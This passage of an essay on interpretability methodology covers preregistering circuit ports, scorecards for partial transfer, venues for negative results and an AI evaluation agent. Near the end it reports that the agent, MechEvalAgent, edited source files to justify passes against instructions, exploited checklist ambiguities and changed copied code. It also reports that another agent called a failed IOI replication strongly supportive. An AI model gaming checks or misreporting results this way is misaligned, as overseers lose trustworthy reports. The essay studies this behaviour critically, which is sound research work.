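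Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer head. The controls were supposed to represent the rest of the network, but the rule had allowed a layer that the circuit uses. Gupta and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results. They then set rules for a second round that also excluded the writer layer, and drew 20 new random sets for each pair of checkpoints. All 80 results, counting both directions, had an M between −0.3 and 0.3. Swapping layer 17 alone in Tulu gave M values of 0.68 and 0.64.

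Gupta and colleagues report the failed rule in the main text and state that they found the explanation on the same test questions. In an appendix, they list thirteen rules that they didn't meet. They disclose a programming error that put the wrong layers into six of eight random sets in an early run. They excluded all eight sets from the analysis but kept them in the released results. The project log gives dates for the rules, but no outside service verified those dates.

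### What protection is left after a revision

Gupta and colleagues kept the first rule on record, so readers can still apply it. By that rule, the effect in Tulu was not specific to the six middle layers. The results still support a weaker claim, that the difference passes through layers in the circuit and that the researchers found no other layers that carry it.

The second round of controls could have refuted this weaker claim, but it wasn't a very demanding test. Ten of the sets in the first round had already avoided all the circuit's layers, and their M was between −0.29 and 0.14, so the researchers had good reason to expect new sets of this kind to pass. Both rounds also used the same test questions. If some quirk of those questions had made layer 17 look important, it would have affected both rounds, so new questions would have restored more of the protection.

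Readers also have to trust the dates in the log. The thirteen failures make the dates easier to trust, since someone who invented the rules afterwards would have had little reason to include so many that failed. A registered report might have avoided the problem altogether, because a reviewer could have asked before the experiment why a control was allowed to include a writer layer.

Another revision is harder to defend than excluding the writer layer, which at least had a justification based on what that layer does. When Gupta and colleagues tested two other kinds of hint, they required both random controls in each comparison to stay below 0.3, and one reached 0.47. They then increased the number of controls to eight and required only 90% of the results to stay below 0.3. The new run passed, with 45 of 48 results below 0.3. Some relaxation is reasonable, because a larger set of controls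 is more likely to include an extreme one. But the new run would have failed the old rule, and they chose the new rule after seeing the 0.47.

Missing a criterion set in advance can also lead researchers to make a more accurate claim. In a related test, the researchers scaled the attention to the hint so that one checkpoint's reader heads attended to the suggested letter about as often as the other's. They had required an M of at least 0.6 in all four comparisons, but the lowest was 0.51, so they claim only that the intervention moved susceptibility at least halfway.

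### Searching hundreds of heads

When a user objects to a model's correct answer, the model either holds its answer or flips to a wrong one. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that separates the two outcomes in eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before collecting data, they committed six hypotheses and their pass rules to a code repository, which is now public.

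They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen hold. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required at least 0.70. Only the three largest models passed: Qwen-7B (0.778), Qwen-14B (0.720) and Llama-8B (0.710).

One hypothesis was that a single attention head might carry the signal in a model where the overall direction failed. Testing this meant scoring every head, from 336 in the smallest models to 1,920 in the largest. In a search this large, some heads will look good by luck. If each of Qwen-3B's 576 heads had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 29 would pass.

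Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for this as follows:

1. They shuffled the flip and hold labels among the answers to each question, which removes any real link between activations and outcomes.
2. They scored every head on the shuffled data and kept only the highest score.
3. They repeated this 200 times.
4. They required a head's real score to exceed the 95th percentile of those 200 highest scores.

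The best real head therefore has to score higher than the best head would by chance. In Qwen-0.5B, the best head scored 0.742, which would pass a simple threshold of 0.70, but the threshold from shuffled data was also 0.742, so the head failed.

Qwen-3B satisfied the hypothesis as literally stated. Its best head scored 0.706 against a threshold of 0.700. Three heads exceeded the threshold, but they were in layers 2, 29 and 35, and Aamir and Bin Adil dismissed them as noise.

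There are two further reasons to agree with them. First, the correction covers the number of heads but not the number of models. Five models had no usable direction and so could have satisfied the hypothesis. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Second, the preregistration named only four models, and Qwen-3B wasn't one of them. Aamir and Bin Adil added the other four later and labelled those models' results exploratory. Of the four preregistered models, Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B had no usable direction, and no head passed in either, so the hypothesis failed in the models chosen to test it.

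One preregistered rule was a mistake: each head also had to exceed the average of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. Qwen-7B's best head scored 0.840, above the corrected threshold of 0.821, but the model failed because this rule required 0.924. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the failure as the main result and reported the results without the faulty rule alongside it. Removing the rule does not strengthen support for the hypothesis, because the three models that would then pass already had a usable overall direction.

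The preregistration also required them to remove the direction from any model that passed and measure how often the model still flipped. Removing it reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen-7B and had no detectable effect in Llama-8B. They postponed the run on Qwen-14B because of a spending limit they had set in advance, and listed this as a deviation. The missing run matters because they argue that stronger directions have more causal effect, and they have only three models to support that claim. A spending limit protects better against selective reporting if the plan says which runs to drop first.

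Das preregistered a different kind of rule, the one that kept the Bunny rerun separate from the criticism of the gaze-head score. Other researchers could adopt a similar rule and, if their port fails, report the failure separately from any criticism of the original study.

### A plan for porting the IOI circuit

The following draft is for a model family in which nobody has looked for the IOI circuit. The numbers are suggestions because the field has no agreed standards.

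| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | Name movers copy the remaining name, S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and duplicate-token or induction heads signal the repeat |
| Models | Explore one size freely, then test the claim in two others, listed by exact checkpoint |
| Data | 500 sentences to find the heads and 500 new ones to test them, with a fixed list of names |
| Task-accuracy gate | The model must prefer the right name in at least 90% of the test sentences |
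| Head roles | A name mover must copy at least half of the names in Wang and colleagues' test. Patching any head must change the next step in the predicted direction |
| Faithfulness threshold | With at most 20% of the model's heads, the circuit must reach 80% of the score that GPT-2 small's circuit gets with the same code |
| Random controls | The circuit must beat 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, all from outside the circuit |
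| Positive control | The same code must find the known name movers in GPT-2 small, and induction heads in the new model |
| Stopping rule | Add no sentences after seeing results. Repeat a run only after finding a specific bug, and report both runs. If money runs out, drop the largest model and say so |

The plan then has to turn these results into one verdict for each model:

- **Match:** the model has all three roles, and the circuit reaches the faithfulness threshold and beats every random set.
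- **Partial match:** the model has name movers and the circuit beats every random set, but another role is missing or the faithfulness score is too low.
- **Null result:** the run is valid, but the model has no name movers or the circuit fails to beat every random set.
- **Invalid run:** the model fails the task-accuracy gate or the code fails the positive control.

Another researcher might call S-inhibition heads without name movers a partial match. Either choice is defensible, but the researcher has to make it before seeing the results. The suppressing heads need a separate prediction because their effect on the right answer differs between GPT-2 small and the later ports. The researcher could predict that these heads suppress the wrong name, as they do in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, and report the outcome without letting it change the verdict.

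The 20% size limit is there because a circuit that includes most of the model will recover most of its behaviour. GPT-2 small's circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The copying threshold of one half is well above the average head's score in GPT-2 small and well below the name movers' scores.

A single random set would be a poor control. Das steered one audio model with five random sets of 29 heads, all with the same number of heads in each layer, and the success rates ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. With 20 random sets as controls, a circuit no better than a random set would beat them all only about once in 21 attempts.

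Researchers use the exploratory model to fix their code, find out which names the tokenizer splits, and measure the noise floor. Its results don't count towards the verdict. It should also be trained separately from the models in the test, but models in the same family sometimes aren't. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B and training them to imitate larger models. Confirming a circuit from one of these models in another would be weaker evidence than confirming it in a separately trained model.

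### Is circuit work too exploratory to preregister?

Researchers often discover mechanisms by exploring a model without a definite hypothesis. Wang and colleagues, for example, could hardly have preregistered a prediction about negative name movers before anyone knew such heads existed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede the general point for NLP and quote two statisticians who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance.

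This is a good argument against requiring preregistration for discovery, but a port begins with somebody else's published claim. The researchers already know which heads to look for and what those heads should do. They don't know how the new architecture will complicate the tests, but they can learn this in the exploratory model. If they discover an unexpected type of head in a confirmatory model, they can still report it, labelled as exploratory, and test it in the next model.

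In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, one of two invented philosophers worries that preregistration would push researchers towards safe, predictable hypotheses. For ports, the safe choice would be to test a close relative of the source model, such as a fine-tuned version. A high success rate among preregistered ports would then be weak evidence that findings carry over to less similar models. Registered reports can reduce this problem if, before accepting the plan, reviewers ask whether a null result would be informative.

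The dialogue also suggests that researchers should be free to reclassify a confirmatory study as exploratory. A team porting a finding could use that freedom to reclassify every failure. The paper should therefore keep the original verdict, as the paper by Gupta and colleagues does, even if the team goes on to explore why the port failed. One reviewer of the dialogue proposed that researchers publish an intermediate report on the preregistered test before moving on to other hypotheses.

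### Running the experiment first

In a clinical trial, registration is due before the first patient receives treatment. Research on a public language model has no such clear deadline. A researcher can spend an afternoon looking for name movers in a new model, find them, and then register a plan to look for them. If the search fails, the researcher can register a port to some other model instead. Søgaard and colleagues make a similar argument about preliminary exploration of a dataset and conclude that selective registration could let publication bias continue.

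One reply in their dialogue is to register before collecting the data, which would encourage researchers to create new test sets. That works less well for ports, because someone who has already found the circuit in a model knows that it will probably appear on new test sentences too. The model itself has to be new. Researchers could register a plan for the next model in a family before its release, or train new copies from different random seeds after registering, so that nobody could have looked at the model beforehand.

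For models that are already public, the plan should list every earlier run on them, including informal ones. This relies on honesty, and van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can stop a dishonest researcher from registering a finished study or filing several competing plans. But a researcher who wouldn't volunteer a failed informal run might still disclose it when asked directly.

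In van Miltenburg and colleagues' experience, preregistration adds little work to a project, which weakens the objection some researchers may also raise that experiments are too quick to be worth planning. Registered reports take longer because reviewers have to read the plan as well as the paper. A public, time-stamped plan is probably enough for a quick port to one small model, while a comparison of many large models could justify the extra review.

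### Choosing thresholds

The thresholds of 0.6 for M and 0.70 for AUROC don't follow from the definitions of those metrics, and a pass can be misleading. Llama-8B's direction, for example, passed with 0.710, but removing it had no detectable effect. A reader who knew only that the model had passed would have expected a larger effect.

Even an arbitrary threshold prevents a team from choosing a more convenient one later. The team should still report the score and its uncertainty so readers can apply a different threshold. If a rule turns out to be faulty, the team can report the verdicts with and without it, as Aamir and Bin Adil did.

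Preregistering a threshold shows readers that researchers didn't adjust it to fit the results, but doesn't ensure that it is strict enough. If Tigges and colleagues had preregistered their loose copying threshold for Pythia, the same heads would have passed. Before registering a threshold, researchers can try it on GPT-2 small, where they know which heads are name movers, and on random heads in the exploratory model. If many random heads pass, the threshold is too low.

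## Reporting degrees of match instead of success or failure

Fixing a threshold in advance keeps a team from moving it later, but readers still can't tell from a pass or fail how far the result was from the threshold. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched Qwen2.5-7B for circuits that answer questions about one of eight boxes. Two transfers between boxes both failed by the study's rule, but by very different margins. On questions about the eighth box, the third box's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.39, which was 54 percentage points below the eighth box's own circuit. On questions about the fourth box, the eighth box's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, only 5.9 points below the fourth box's own circuit, and that gap was just larger than the noise floor.

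"Partial match" is as coarse a label as "success" or "failure". It fits both the IOI port to GPT-2 Medium, where a suppressing head had the opposite effect on the right answer, and the box-swapping port to Llama-3.2 3B, where one group of heads didn't perform its expected function. Someone who wants to use either finding in another model needs to know which part failed.

### A scorecard for ports

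A scorecard can show separately how well each part of a finding carries over to another model. The scorecard here uses three of Trott's five axes (function, relations and position) and adds behaviour and causal effect.

| Row | Estimate | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The target model's accuracy on the task | Guessing | Perfect accuracy |
| Component roles | Share of the proposed components that pass the test for their role | Random components from the same layers | The source model's components, tested with the same code |
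| Causal effect | Performance that the circuit recovers | Matched random controls | The full target model, or the best circuit found directly in it |
| Connections | Share of the claimed connections that have the predicted effect | Random connections between the same layers | A repeat search in the same model |
| Position | Overlap in where the components are | Random components from the same layers | A repeat search in the same model |

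The floor is the score that chance would produce. The ceiling is the score that imperfect methods would be expected to produce if the mechanism were the same. Each row also needs an estimate of how much its numbers would change if the researchers repeated the work. The noise floor for the box circuits covers only part of this variation, because the researchers scored the same circuit on resampled test prompts without repeating the search.

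The three numbers give a rescaled score, in the same form as the faithfulness ratio:

rescaled score = (estimate − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Researchers should report the original numbers too, because this ratio becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. In one set of box prompts, the fully ablated Qwen2.5-7B (the floor) scored almost as well as the full model (the ceiling). The noise floor for faithfulness was about 122 percentage points, so the researchers had to exclude the comparison.

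The rows need to stay separate because a finding can score well in one and poorly in another, and an average would hide the difference. The same study searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and box questions. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit seems to have combined two mechanisms, so its high causal score is weak evidence of what its components do.

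### High overlap without transfer

The main experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows why structural overlap needs a lower and an upper reference point. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name in the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

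They measured structural overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the connections would score about 0.05/1.95, or 0.026. Circuits found from disjoint halves of the same variant's data scored 0.580, so repeating the search on different data from the same variant recovers only part of the circuit.

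The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48. With 0.026 as the floor and 0.580 as the ceiling, the rescaled scores are

(0.30 − 0.026) / (0.580 − 0.026) ≈ 49%

(0.48 − 0.026) / (0.580 − 0.026) ≈ 82%

Structural overlap can therefore reach 82% of the achievable range even when function does not transfer in either direction. The transferred circuits in these pairs still had a faithfulness of 0.39 to 0.96, so "does not transfer" has a limited meaning here.

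Lower overlap doesn't rule out transfer either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for adding two numbers and the circuit for adding three had an overlap of 0.36, or 60% of the range. Yet each was as faithful on the other's problems as the circuit found on those problems, to two decimal places. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did. A team that knew only the overlap would have had trouble predicting transfer.

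The 0.580 figure is a reference value, not a true maximum. Some pairs of IOI variants that differed only in word order or voice reached 0.86, which rescales to about 151%. One likely reason is that a search with half the prompts gives a noisier circuit. Repeated full-size searches for the same task in the same model would give a better ceiling.

### What changes between models

These comparisons all use task variants within one model. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so researchers have to match heads by function before they can interpret an overlap score.

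The matching step changes both the floor and the ceiling. If researchers match each head to the most similar of 144 heads in another model, some matches will look good by luck, so they should set the floor by putting random heads through the same procedure. They could set the ceiling by training two copies of the source model from different random seeds and comparing their circuits in the same way. If those copies had an overlap of 0.40, a port with an overlap of 0.35 would be close to the ceiling, although it would look mediocre against 0.580. Bali and colleagues' results suggest that this ceiling would be lowest for heads in the middle layers.

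Faithfulness scores are also on different scales in different models, because the full and ablated models score differently. The fairest comparison is between the ported circuit and a circuit found directly in the target model, with the same prompts and number of components.

### Different circuits, same computation

The opposite mistake is to treat low overlap as evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by changing the prompts in a way that shouldn't require a different mechanism. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the models had to produce the target next, which an induction head could do.

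The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed common and rare words. They matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words. For each condition, they made three new datasets and ran a search that removes connections that barely affect the output. With five models, five conditions and three datasets per condition, this produced 75 circuits.

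In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different conditions overlapped by only 0.37 on average, within the range of the seven failed pairs in the other study. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. A researcher with one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have reported two mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, they started from a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved in that condition and in the others. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 in the condition the connections came from and by 0.733 in the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. The connections that seemed specific to one kind of word were therefore about 97% as useful for the other kinds. This percentage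 was at least 93% in three of the other models and 81% in Pythia-70m.

They also copied the model's internal state at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. In Pythia-70m, the answer followed the copied state only 47% of the time, but that model often fails the task anyway.

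A suitable ceiling also makes the structural differences look much smaller. Circuits from the same band overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits from different bands, which puts the ceiling for Pythia-1.4b at about 0.38 to 0.40. The chance floor is about 0.014, since these circuits contain 2.8% of the connections. The overlap of 0.37 between circuits from different bands is therefore 92% to 96% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. With the other study's ceiling of 0.580, it would be 62%. Most of the apparent difference between bands arises because the search doesn't find the same circuit twice.

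One result fits less well with the conclusion that all the circuits do the same thing. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain more of the other circuits' connections. That makes a shared mechanism plausible, but it also means some circuits are less complete than others.

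They also couldn't show that their tests would detect a different mechanism in this setting. They tried a version in which the target came before the five words, but the model got none of the answers right, so there was no second mechanism to compare. The conclusion is well supported for copying in the larger Pythia models but needs testing elsewhere.

Evaluating a circuit by node, which keeps every outgoing connection of its components, can also inflate its causal score compared with evaluating it by edge, which keeps only the selected connections. If the search selected three of a head's 200 outgoing connections, node evaluation keeps the other 197 as well.

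For the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 0.22 higher under node evaluation than under edge evaluation in Pythia-70m. In Pythia-1.4b it was 0.85 higher, so a core that got about 12% of answers right under edge evaluation appeared to get about 97% right. The difference is this large because the core is incomplete, and a circuit that already scores 0.88 under edge evaluation has much less room to gain. Researchers should state in the scorecard which method they used, and they shouldn't count a high node score as evidence that the selected connections matter.

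### How much the numbers vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this variation to the scores that searches use to rank connections. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the average. A search uses these noisy scores to choose which connections to include, so a small change in the data can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

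They then resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average overlap was higher for new datasets of the same general kind (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). Resampling may exaggerate the instability, because each sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. A scorecard should therefore include the method researchers used to repeat the search.

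Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples to be called stable. Their own average is far below 0.8. They recommend that researchers still report circuits that don't meet this minimum, but with a warning, which seems better than withholding them.

The choice of search settings can matter even more than the data. When the task was to complete a date range with a later year, two settings gave circuits in an instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model that were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, but had an overlap of only 0.086. The IOI results for that model are harder to interpret because every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and we can learn little about the mechanism behind a behaviour from instability among circuits that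 don't reproduce it.

Scores for random controls can vary too. Das chose 29 heads in the audio model Ultravox and made them attend to one of six speakers. The model then described that speaker in 38.3% of trials. Five random sets of heads, used as controls, scored between 0.8% and 65.0%. With only one random set, the chosen heads could have looked anywhere from 37 points better than the control to 27 points worse. In another audio model, Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3% and 15.8%, so one control would have been enough there, but a researcher can't know this without drawing several.

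Researchers often calculate the confidence interval by resampling the test items while keeping the same random heads, so it leaves out the variation between sets of heads. They should draw several sets and report the full range of results across them.

The Ultravox results also show how much an uncertain floor can affect a port's score. Ultravox contains an unchanged copy of a text-only Llama model. Das chose 100 heads in the text model, using a written version of the task, and tested the same heads in Ultravox. These heads steered Ultravox to the right speaker in 85.0% of trials, compared with 98.3% for heads chosen in Ultravox and 45.0% for one random set. With that random set as the floor, the rescaled score is 75%. But ten other random sets of 100 heads, tested on different recordings, scored between 0.7% and 66.3%. Using the lowest of these as the floor raises the rescaled score to 86%,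 and using the highest lowers it to 58%.

The position score is better supported. The two lists shared 71 of 100 heads. About 20 would be expected by chance, and 94 were shared when Das repeated the search in Ultravox on new recordings, so the match was 69% of the way from chance to the repeat result. The two models share their language weights, which made this port much easier than one between separately trained models.

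### The scorecard for Llama-7B and Goat

Published numbers can fill in part of a scorecard for the transfer of the entity-tracking circuit from Llama-7B to Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic.

| Row | Estimate | Floor | Ceiling | Rescaled | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.82 accuracy | 0.14 | 1.00 | 79% | |
| Component roles | | | | | |
| Causal effect | 0.73 accuracy | 0.01 | 0.82 | 89% | |
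| Connections | | | | | |
| Position | 54 of 72 heads | | | | |

The rows for roles and connections are blank because there is no overall score to enter. Prakash and colleagues found that patching the same groups of heads had similar effects in both models. That is evidence for a match, but it doesn't show what share of the heads kept their roles or how many random heads would have passed the same test.

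The causal score depends on the choice of floor. Using the guessing rate of 0.14 as the floor lowers the score only slightly, from 89% to 87%. Using Llama-7B's accuracy of 0.66 lowers it to 44%, which means the circuit recovers less than half of Goat's improvement over Llama-7B.

The overlap in the position row is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance and how much to expect from repeating the search in the same model. Goat's own circuit has 175 heads, so it would include some of the original 72 by chance. The 18 original heads it lacks might be missing because fine-tuning changed the mechanism, or because the search gives a different list each time. Repeating the search in Llama-7B with new prompts would help separate these explanations.

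### Would every failure become a partial success?

One objection is that a scorecard makes it easier to avoid admitting failure. A team whose circuit has no causal effect in the target model could cite a respectable position score and claim a partial match. With five rows to choose from, and several possible floors and ceilings for each, most teams would find an encouraging result to report in the abstract.

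This is a serious problem if the team chooses what to emphasise after seeing the results. To avoid it, the team should set its thresholds beforehand, as Gupta and colleagues did for substantial, partial and null transfer. For a scorecard, the plan should also specify which rows determine the verdict and define every floor and ceiling. Otherwise, a team could turn Goat's 44% into 89% without changing any data.

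For example, a plan could require the circuit to beat all 20 random controls and reach at least 50% of the achievable range for causal effect. If a valid test showed that the circuit missed either requirement, the team would report a null result. If the uncertainty range included the 50% threshold, the team would call the result inconclusive. The other rows, such as the position score, would help explain the verdict but couldn't change it.

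The team also has to list in its plan which rows it will measure, because otherwise it could leave a row blank to hide an unwelcome result. Some blanks are reasonable when GPU time is limited. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of it for their full set of searches, and they recommend at least three searches per condition. A small team might have enough GPU time to repeat searches for only one row. It should choose the row on which the verdict depends and mark the others as unmeasured before the experiment begins.

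## Getting negative replications published

Even a well-documented null result helps nobody else until the team publishes it. Ideally, anyone who reads the original paper would also find the failed port, but no existing outlet ensures that.

### Where a failed port can appear in 2026

An ordinary conference paper carries the most prestige. This year NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes "Negative Results" among the contribution types that main-track authors choose from. Such a paper must mainly contribute an understanding of the negative result, so a team that knows only that a circuit is missing would probably have to find out why. The alternative is to put the failed port in the appendix of a paper about something else, as Tang and colleagues did with their search for a removal circuit.

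Some workshops specialise in negative results, including the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Its seventh edition is in Budapest in late October, alongside the language-processing conference EMNLP. It takes papers of up to four pages, and several topics in its call would suit a paper on a failed port, such as ablations showing that a component contributes something different from what its developers reported. A past programme lists an interpretability paper called *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

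I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a series of workshops at larger conferences. Its ICLR 2026 workshop, which the conference programme lists on 27 April, invited negative results about large language models. The next workshop, in December, covers only AI in biology, according to its NeurIPS page. In 2025, ICBINB also accepted "tiny papers" of at most two pages, a format that would fit most failed ports.

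The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began in 2018 and this year becomes an official NeurIPS track. In the NeurIPS announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers write that partial failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. Papers must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published from 2025 onwards, which excludes replications of the original papers on induction heads, the IOI circuit and the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B. The call does not set this limit for the journal, so a failed port of an older circuit could presumably still appear in TMLR. The journal also gives some papers a reproducibility certification, and a TMLR digest (2026) lists two new certifications in one week in May.

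| Outlet | Active in 2026? | Review | Permanence | How a reader of the original paper would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Yes | Full peer review | Proceedings | Citations, or a search of titles |
| Appendix | Yes | Along with the rest of the paper | Same as the paper | Only by reading the whole paper |
| Insights workshop | Yes, in October | Its own, or reviews from a shared system | Proceedings with permanent identifiers | Citations, or a joint discussion at the workshop |
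| ICBINB | Yes, but December is biology only | Double-blind in 2025 | Papers hosted on OpenReview in 2025 | Citations |
| MLRC | Yes, for claims from 2025 onwards | Full journal review, then a light check | Journal | Citations, helped by the certification |
| Forum post | Yes | Comments from readers | The post may disappear | A link, if somebody adds one |

Failed replications are hard to find through citations. A citation index lists later papers that mention the original but usually doesn't show which of them tested its result or what they found. This year the Insights workshop is trying a better approach by inviting researchers with accepted papers to nominate the work that reported the original positive result, so that the organisers can arrange joint discussions. That should help attendees, but not someone who downloads the original paper a year later.

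Deadlines also limit where teams can publish. Insights closed to direct submissions on 1 June, and MLRC required a journal acceptance by 30 September. A team that fails to reproduce a finding in another model this month can submit to TMLR, post on a forum or wait for next year's workshops.

### Attaching results to a claim

In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose organising the research record around claims instead of papers. They want an online platform where researchers keep reviewing work after publication. It would hold what they call "meta-results", which are useful results and comments that don't exist as papers, such as criticisms, negative results, replications and half-finished experiments.

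A researcher would upload an experiment to a repository with its hypothesis, evidence and code. Other users could comment on it, copy it and continue it, and the repository would record who contributed what. A claim could have its own page, which would collect results from many papers and link the claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. Readers could mark each link as weak or strong, and the repository would warn a claim's followers if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

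The page for the claim that some heads in the IOI circuit work against the right answer could link to Wang and colleagues' evidence from GPT-2 small, the GPT-2 Medium and Pythia ports that contradict the claim, and any repository where someone tried a new model and gave up. A newcomer could then find all of this in a few minutes. Lan and colleagues mention a causal-scrubbing test of the IOI circuit that one of the circuit's discoverers reported in a forum comment, and they would like such results to be easier to find, along with any later answers to the questions they raise.

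Their main example of the need for such a system is research on neural networks that learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third. A 2023 paper and a 2024 paper gave contradictory explanations of how the networks do this, though both had passed peer review and looked credible. In 2025 a third paper brought the two explanations into one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both were partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because their experimental methods differed.

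This case shows why conflicting results need to be read together. Someone who found only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it, and someone who found both might have concluded that one was simply wrong. But an ordinary paper resolved the conflict, so the case doesn't show that a platform would have resolved it sooner. Reconciling the explanations took new research, and gathering the papers on one page would at best have shown the disagreement to more people who could do that research.

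Lan and colleagues suggest that software could lower a claim's score automatically when something it depends on fails. This needs some care with ports. If the IOI circuit is missing from a new model, that counts against the claim that the circuit recurs in other models, but it shouldn't lower confidence in the account of GPT-2 small. The platform would have to store the two claims separately, or each failed port would make sound work on the source model look doubtful.

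Nobody knows yet whether researchers would use the platform. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users and has none so far. Their best evidence that people would use it is that researchers already hold discussions of this kind on forums without a formal reward.

### MechEvalAgent

Checking a replication takes time, and reviewers rarely run the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether an AI agent could do that part of the work. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and evaluates interpretability research from the plan, the report, the code and data, and a guide to the code. It works through a checklist of pass-or-fail questions under three headings:

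- **Coherence:** do the conclusions match the recorded results, and did the researchers carry out their plan?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the same results? The agent that makes this attempt can't see the original report, because it might otherwise copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the two.
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold for at least one example in a new model, and for at least one new input? The agent has up to three tries to find a suitable model or input.

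The researchers applied it to 30 pieces of work. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results such as the IOI circuit and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, and one of them evaluated each piece with the same checklist.

The experts found 87 problems, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. One was in a replication of a circuit that predicts acronyms, where the original report gave a correlation of 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the first agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent pointed out that ablating the supposed circuit did less damage than ablating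 random components (0.73 times as much), which undermines the claim that the circuit matters.

An AI agent's replication of the IOI circuit is the most worrying case, because the published record already favours success. The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents that do this are relying on published conclusions from their training data.

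MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on over 80% of checklist items, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could only read the report or couldn't run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per evaluation on average, and 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the agents' work and about an hour for the human-written repositories.

The figure of 51 extra problems should be treated with some caution. The researchers ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, whereas one expert judged each item once, so the agent had three chances to find a fault. Some of the disagreements were about minor matters, such as whether a block of code copied to run on new inputs was redundant. The experts rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of the three runs and had helped to build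 the system. An appendix also gives averages of problems found only by the agent, which add up to about 137 across the 30 projects rather than 51.

MechEvalAgent made errors that could lead an evaluator to report a failed port as successful. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored changes. It also tended to exploit ambiguities in the checklist to give a pass. When it was supposed to rerun code exactly, it sometimes ran only selected functions or changed the code it had copied.

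The system's weakest part is its check on new models, which is the closest it comes to porting a finding. Sometimes the agent only ran a very general test, such as whether the early layers had the same function in the new model, which the experts considered insufficient. All the failures of generalisability were in human-written repositories, so the IOI replication with the −4.2% circuit didn't fail this part of the checklist.

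### Agents that already know the answer

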